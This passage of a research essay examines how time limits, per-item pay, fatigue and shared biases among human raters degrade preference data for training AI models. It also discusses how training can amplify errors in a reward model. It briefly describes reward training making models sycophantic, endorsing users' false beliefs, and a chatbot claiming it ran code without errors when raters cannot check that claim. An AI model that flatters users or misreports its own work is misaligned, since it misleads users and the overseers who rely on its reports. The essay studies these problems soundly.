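Experts can miss mistakes too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

### What more time can and cannot fix

A rater can miss the same error for several reasons, and a longer limit helps with only some of them.

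| Why the rater misses the error | Would more time help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Has not read the relevant part | Yes | Shorter items, or several items about one source |
| Doubts a claim but has not checked it | Yes, if the rater has a way to check | Search results beside the answer |
| Does not notice anything to check | Sometimes | A list of possible flaws |
| Lacks the expertise to recognize it | Rarely | A qualified rater |
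| Cannot see the information that would reveal it | No | Access to that information |

The QuALITY readers who had 45 seconds mostly faced the first problem, and extra time is most likely to remove errors of that kind. The people who evaluated summaries mostly faced the third problem. More time gives such raters more chances to notice a flaw, but they may spend it rereading an answer that already seems fine.

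A lack of expertise differs from distraction and time pressure because more time to reread does not fix it. Someone who cannot program will not find a subtle bug in 10 minutes, and probably not in an hour. Wen's programming evaluators had relevant skills but still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs, so they may have faced several of these problems at once.

Even a qualified rater with plenty of time may be unable to check an answer if information is missing. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it has run a program and found no errors. A rater who sees only this message, and not a record of what the chatbot did, can judge only whether the claim sounds plausible.

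A company can sometimes supply the information raters lack, but raters need time to read it. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that people were better at detecting a language model's false statements when they saw web search results. They also thought less of the model, since they now knew how often it was wrong. But a rater with three minutes to judge two long answers might never look at search results, even if they are on the screen.

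## How closely laboratory distraction and deadlines resemble a rater's time budget

Unlike a student who tracks a flashing X during a speech, a rater with three minutes to judge two long answers can reread a passage, compare the answers or perhaps skip the task, but may earn less by stopping to check. Because of these differences, an effect measured in the laboratory may be larger or smaller than the effect on raters.

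| Feature | Typical laboratory experiment | Rating AI answers | Laboratory effect is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Attention, because of a second task | Time | Too large for the parts a rater reads |
| Access to the message | Often heard once | On screen throughout | Too large |
| Number of messages | One | Often two, side by side | Too large for short answers, too small for long ones |
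| What people report | Agreement with a proposal | A verdict on quality | Too large |
| Amount of work | One session | Hundreds of items | Uncertain, since practice helps and fatigue harms |
| Pay | Rarely depends on speed | Often depends on speed | Too small |
| Searching and skipping | Not possible | Sometimes possible | Too large, if raters have time to search or can afford to skip |

A second task can interrupt a listener's thinking throughout a speech, affecting every argument. A rater who is short of time can still give full attention to part of an answer, and mainly misses what they have no time to read. Some people face both distraction and time pressure. An internet safety evaluator told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she works at home while her daughter plays and naps, because she can't afford childcare.

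Seeing two answers together can make a difference between them obvious. Each student in the scanner experiment read about only one scanner, but anyone who read both versions would notice at once that one scanner took seconds and the other took minutes. Comparison doesn't help if both answers repeat the same false claim, though, and it doubles the reading.

Whether readers agree with an argument is also a poor measure of how they would rate its quality. A distracted rater might still notice a doubtful claim, as Albarracin and Wyer's readers apparently could, even if noticing it would hardly have changed the rater's own opinion.

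On the other hand, most laboratory messages contain only strong arguments or only weak ones. An AI answer may contain nine sound claims and one serious error, and a rater who reads only the beginning can easily miss the error. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate how much limited time affects ratings of such answers.

### The closest match

A limit on how long people can see a written text is the laboratory manipulation that most resembles a rater's time budget. Sparks and Areni used such a limit, but they mainly measured attitudes. Research on search engines is a better test because it measures whether people judge correctly. In these experiments, people decide whether a document is relevant to a topic, and researchers compare their answers with those of official assessors.

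In *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) had 48 people, almost all students, each judge the relevance of 120 newspaper articles, half of which were relevant. Everyone worked under each of three time limits, and half the time they saw a paragraph-long excerpt instead of the full article.

| Time limit | Average time used | Correct | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
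|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 72% | 64% | 23% |

The shortest limit barely affected overall accuracy, but people accepted more irrelevant articles under it, and the increase was statistically significant. Hurried readers in the headline experiment similarly believed more false headlines. But Rahbariasl's participants also accepted slightly more relevant articles under the shortest limit, so haste mostly made them more willing to accept articles of either kind. Their ability to tell the two kinds apart fell only a little, and that fall could be due to chance. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), which reports a version of the study with 60 participants, also found that a 15-second limit did not significantly reduce the quality of judgments.

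Maddalena's *Crowdsourcing Relevance* describes four experiments in which paid online workers in the United States and India did a similar task. Without a time limit, half the judgments took 13 seconds or less. Maddalena measured how closely the workers' majority verdicts matched those of expert assessors, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without a limit, agreement was .50 for US workers and .47 for Indian workers. When workers could see the same documents for at most 15 seconds, it was .49 for US workers and .50 for Indian workers. Results were mostly worse with limits of 3 and 7 seconds.

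Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, conclude that time limits improve judgments and that 25 to 30 seconds is best. The 15-second results support the more modest conclusion that a moderate limit does no harm. The clearest improvement came in the last experiment, where US workers reached .61 with 30 seconds. Workers in that experiment had to look at each document for the full 30 seconds before answering, so the limit also kept them from rushing, which may be why they did better.

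These experiments suggest that a time limit does little harm until people can no longer read what they need, and that people often leave extra time unused. They don't show that 15 seconds is enough to rate an AI answer, because they tested judgments of relevance. Those are easier than judging an argument, since people need to see only what a document is about, not whether its reasons are good.

The 1976 tuition experiments are a poor model of a rater's time budget. Students heard the message once, did a second task throughout, and reported only their attitudes, and all three features probably exaggerate the effect of distraction. Sped-up recordings and deadlines of less than a second are also poor models. A rater can slow down for a difficult sentence, which a sped-up recording doesn't allow, and the deadlines begin only after people have finished reading.

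### When checking costs money

Experimenters try to change only capacity. A time budget linked to pay also changes motivation, because a rater who could check a claim may decide that checking isn't worth the money.

A rater who is paid per item and cares only about money may skip a check even with no time limit. Suppose the rater earns $1.25 per item and normally takes five minutes, or $15 an hour. An extra minute of checking then costs 25 cents in lost earnings. Suppose also that this minute makes a wrong rating 10 percentage points less likely, that the contractor audits one rating in 20, and that each mistake it finds costs the rater $5. The extra minute saves the rater an average of 0.10 × 0.05 × $5, or 2.5 cents. The penalty would have to reach $50 for the check to break even. These figures are invented, and many raters care about doing the job well for its own sake.

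*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) similarly points out that pay per task rewards people for rushing. Hourly pay should remove that reward, but a contractor may still set productivity quotas, as many do with AETs. Pay can also influence the verdict. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about a task that gave people two hours to make an AI model misbehave and paid nothing if they failed. Those workers had a reason to count a doubtful case as a success.

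Experiments on pay give mixed results. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) randomly assigned 800 online workers to four payment schemes for a spot-the-difference task and found that higher pay produced better work. But *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) summarizes earlier studies in which higher pay improved quality, improved it only up to a point, or made no difference.

The difficulty of the task may explain some of this disagreement. In *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016), 1,135 workers labelled emotions after reading different descriptions of how their work would be rewarded. The descriptions did not reliably affect labels on easy items but clearly affected labels on hard ones, where workers who read only an appeal to their honesty agreed least. If this holds for AI answers, time pressure will harm difficult ratings most, and these already need the most time.

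None of these studies varied pay and time limits together. An experiment could give raters either three or fifteen minutes per item and pay half of each group by the hour and half by the item. If, among raters with fifteen minutes, those paid by the item still made more mistakes than those paid by the hour, motivation would be part of the problem.

### Hundreds of items

Raters do the same task far more often than laboratory participants do, so they have more chance to improve and to tire. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) examined about nine million image annotations that online workers produced over several months. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy hardly changed from beginning to end. It went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking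 other people's answers. Workers also became about 25% faster at checking, taking 3.4 seconds per answer instead of 4.5.

This suggests that practice can save time without reducing accuracy, but these workers had unusually good conditions. They had at least an hour for tasks that took three or four minutes, and could stop whenever they were tired. People who found the work exhausting may have left before completing 100 tasks. Hata and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing answers with the majority vote of other workers, so they could not have detected a mistake that most workers shared.

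About 7% of the workers who described images saved effort by writing phrases so general that they would fit almost any picture. The phrases were accurate, so a simple check for errors would not have caught them. An AI rater could similarly write "clear and helpful" about every answer.

*Cascading Biases* (2022) also found little sign of fatigue. The number of items annotators had completed was almost unrelated to five indicators of taking shortcuts, such as working very fast or copying text (average correlations between −.09 and .02).

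In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement among the students fell from .92 in the first batch to .60 in the seventh, where 1 is complete agreement. They also gave the same label several times in a row more often as the work went on, which might mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

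Rushing does not seem to explain the decline in agreement. The time between labels fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the students sped up most before their agreement fell. Agreement was lowest on tweets they labelled more than a day apart, and the later batches overlapped with tests and end-of-term work. With only three students, it is hard to separate tiredness from changes in how each one understood the labels.

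People who are free to take breaks can apparently keep up simple work for months, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that raters get worse with every item they judge. It is less clear whether raters can keep up the work when they judge long arguments under a timer, since neither the image workers nor the students faced both conditions.

### When more raters make the result worse

Developers often hope that mistakes by individual raters will cancel out in a large dataset. Whether they do depends on why the raters make mistakes. Suppose a rater compares two answers, and cues such as length and a confident tone favour the worse one. In a simple model, the chance of choosing the better answer is

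1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × quality advantage + *b* × cue advantage))

The rater responds to quality with strength *a* and to cues with strength *b*. In this example, the better answer leads by 1 in quality and trails by 1 in cues, so the sum in the formula is *a* − *b*. The table compares a rater who has enough time with two kinds of hurried rater. All the numbers are invented.

| | *a* | *b* | One rater is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
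|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | 2 | 0.5 | 82% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Hurried, only *a* falls | 0.25 | 0.5 | 44% | 34% | 10% |
| Hurried, both fall to a quarter | 0.5 | 0.125 | 59% | 74% | 97% |

If both weights fall, hurried raters become erratic but still lean slightly towards the better answer, so the majority of a large enough group of independent raters will almost always choose it. If only the weight on quality falls, raters lean slightly towards the worse answer, and the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

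A reward model trained on many such choices by raters with enough time would score the better answer 1.5 points higher than the other. Trained on the hurried raters' choices, it would score the better answer only 0.375 points higher if both weights had fallen, and 0.25 points lower if only *a* had fallen.

The next stage of training can enlarge these differences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealized form of this training, which multiplies the odds of giving one answer rather than another by e^(β × difference in reward). β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its original behaviour to gain reward. Suppose a model originally gives the two answers equally often. The table shows how often it gives the better one after training.

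| Reward model learned from | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried raters, only *a* fell | 27% | 12% |
| Hurried raters, both fell | 82% | 95% |

Stronger training compensates for erratic raters, because the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. But if the raters' judgments have led the reward model to rank the wrong answer higher, stronger training makes the results worse.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They proved that training makes sycophancy more common if sycophantic answers tend to receive higher rewards, and traced those higher rewards to biased preferences among raters. They did not study time limits, but the same reasoning would apply to a confident tone if hurried raters favoured it.

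If hurried raters stopped responding to quality but were otherwise unaffected, and the rest had enough time, about 84% of raters would have to be hurried before the average rater preferred the worse answer. A smaller group could still reduce the better answer's advantage. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point about raters whose work distresses them in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. In their model, if a fraction *f* of ratings shifts by an amount δ, the average shifts by *f* × δ however many ratings the developer collects. They have no data from raters, so the size of any real shift is unknown.

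Raters who share a contractor, a time limit and a set of instructions may also make similar mistakes. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between ratings within a group is .1. Their ratings are as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. For the erratic raters in the table, that correlation would reduce the chance of a correct majority from almost 100% to about 90%.

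The persuasion experiments don't show which kind of hurried rater is more realistic. In the scanner experiment, the effects of argument strength and confident wording both fell by about a third. If both weights in the model fell by a third, a rater would still be right 73% of the time. But students who skimmed probably missed many of the speaker's hesitations. A cue that raters can see at a glance, such as the length of an answer, may keep its influence, as the two-sentence summary of an expert's career did under load. Hurried raters may therefore be erratic about some cues and consistently misled by others.

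A developer may not be able to tell from average accuracy whether its raters are erratic or misled by cues. Suppose cues favour the better answer in half of pairs and the worse answer in the rest. Raters would be right 56% of the time if only *a* had fallen and 62% if both had. To tell these groups apart, the developer would need pairs in which it already knew that the longer or more confident answer was worse. Adding raters would improve the results for those pairs if the raters were erratic, and worsen them if cues were misleading the raters.

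### Remedies

A longer time limit helps raters who cannot finish reading or look anything up only if they use the extra time. With a 60-second limit, Rahbariasl's participants used 17 seconds on average. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* could spend up to 20 minutes on an evaluation but averaged roughly five, based on a recorded total of about 242 hours for some 3,000 evaluations. They may not have needed longer. Raters paid by the item, however, might stop early because working faster earns them more, so a developer may need to change how it pays them as well as how long it gives them.

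A developer with a fixed budget also has to choose between more time per judgment and more judgments per item. Maddalena compared ten ways to divide 150 seconds of paid work on each document. The table shows four of these ways and how closely the workers' combined judgments agreed with those of experts in each.

| Seconds per judgment | Judgments per document | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
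| 6 | 25 | .54 | .38 |
| 13.7 | 11 | .55 | .48 |
| 30 | 5 | .61 | .50 |
| 50 | 3 | .48 | .49 |

Twenty-five very quick judgments were no better than five slower ones, and among Indian workers they seem to have been worse. We would expect this if hurried workers shared some of their mistakes. However, agreement among US workers was .54 at 25 seconds, .61 at 30 and .54 again at 37.5, so the exact position of the peak means little.

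Breaking an answer into separate claims should help a rater who has time to check but doesn't notice what needs checking. The nearest evidence is from Mendonça and colleagues, whose raters agreed more closely with each other after seeing GPT-4's list of problems. The average correlation between each rater's scores and the group's average rose from .75 to .86. But the correlation between the group's scores and GPT-4's also rose, from .73 to .82, so the raters may have agreed more partly because they deferred to GPT-4, rather than because they judged more accurately.

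Showing people less text can save time, but it may remove something they need. Rahbariasl's participants spent 10.6 seconds on excerpts and 14.9 on full articles, and were about equally accurate overall. Excerpts raised accuracy from 63% to 80% for articles about police dogs but lowered it from 70% to 62% for articles about whether radio waves cause brain cancer, perhaps because readers had to connect information from different parts of the article. A list of separate claims could have the same drawback. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning was sound but the conclusion did not follow from it, so a list would need a separate question about whether the conclusion followed.

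Letting raters skip items they can't judge replaces some guesses with missing answers. In an experiment by Hata and colleagues, some workers had to get 96% of the test questions right to be sure of payment, while others needed only 70%. The stricter rule didn't make workers reliably more accurate. But of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their scores, 200 stopped working once their score fell below 96%. People may therefore leave work they expect to fail rather than try harder at it.

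A rater who skips a difficult item may have to wait unpaid for the next one. Two-thirds of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when none were available. Skipping also doesn't prevent confident mistakes, since a rater who has fallen for a fluent answer has no reason to skip it. If raters skip mostly long or technical answers, the reward model will also learn less about those.

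A developer could instead correct the reward model after the ratings are in. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement with the user just enough to stop training from making sycophancy more common. A similar penalty might work for length or confidence. If only *a* had fallen, removing the effect of cues would leave the better answer with a small reward advantage of 0.25 points. But the developer would have to know which cues had misled the raters, and a longer answer is sometimes better because of what it adds.

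Recording how long raters take can show where to look for mistakes, though it will not improve the ratings themselves. The Setswana researchers could rule out a simple link between speed and disagreement because they knew when the students had entered each label. Speed alone is a poor reason to discard someone's work. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, leaving out the fastest annotator changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower ones. Hata and colleagues had more success using workers' accuracy on their first five tasks to predict their accuracy at the end of their work. Their average error was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points if they assumed that every worker was average.

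According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, datasets available for research often include timestamps but usually lack information about workload, breaks and time on task. To study the effect of a time budget, researchers would also need to know the limit for each item and what happened to a rater's pay when time ran out. Even then, the records would omit any work raters did with the timer off.
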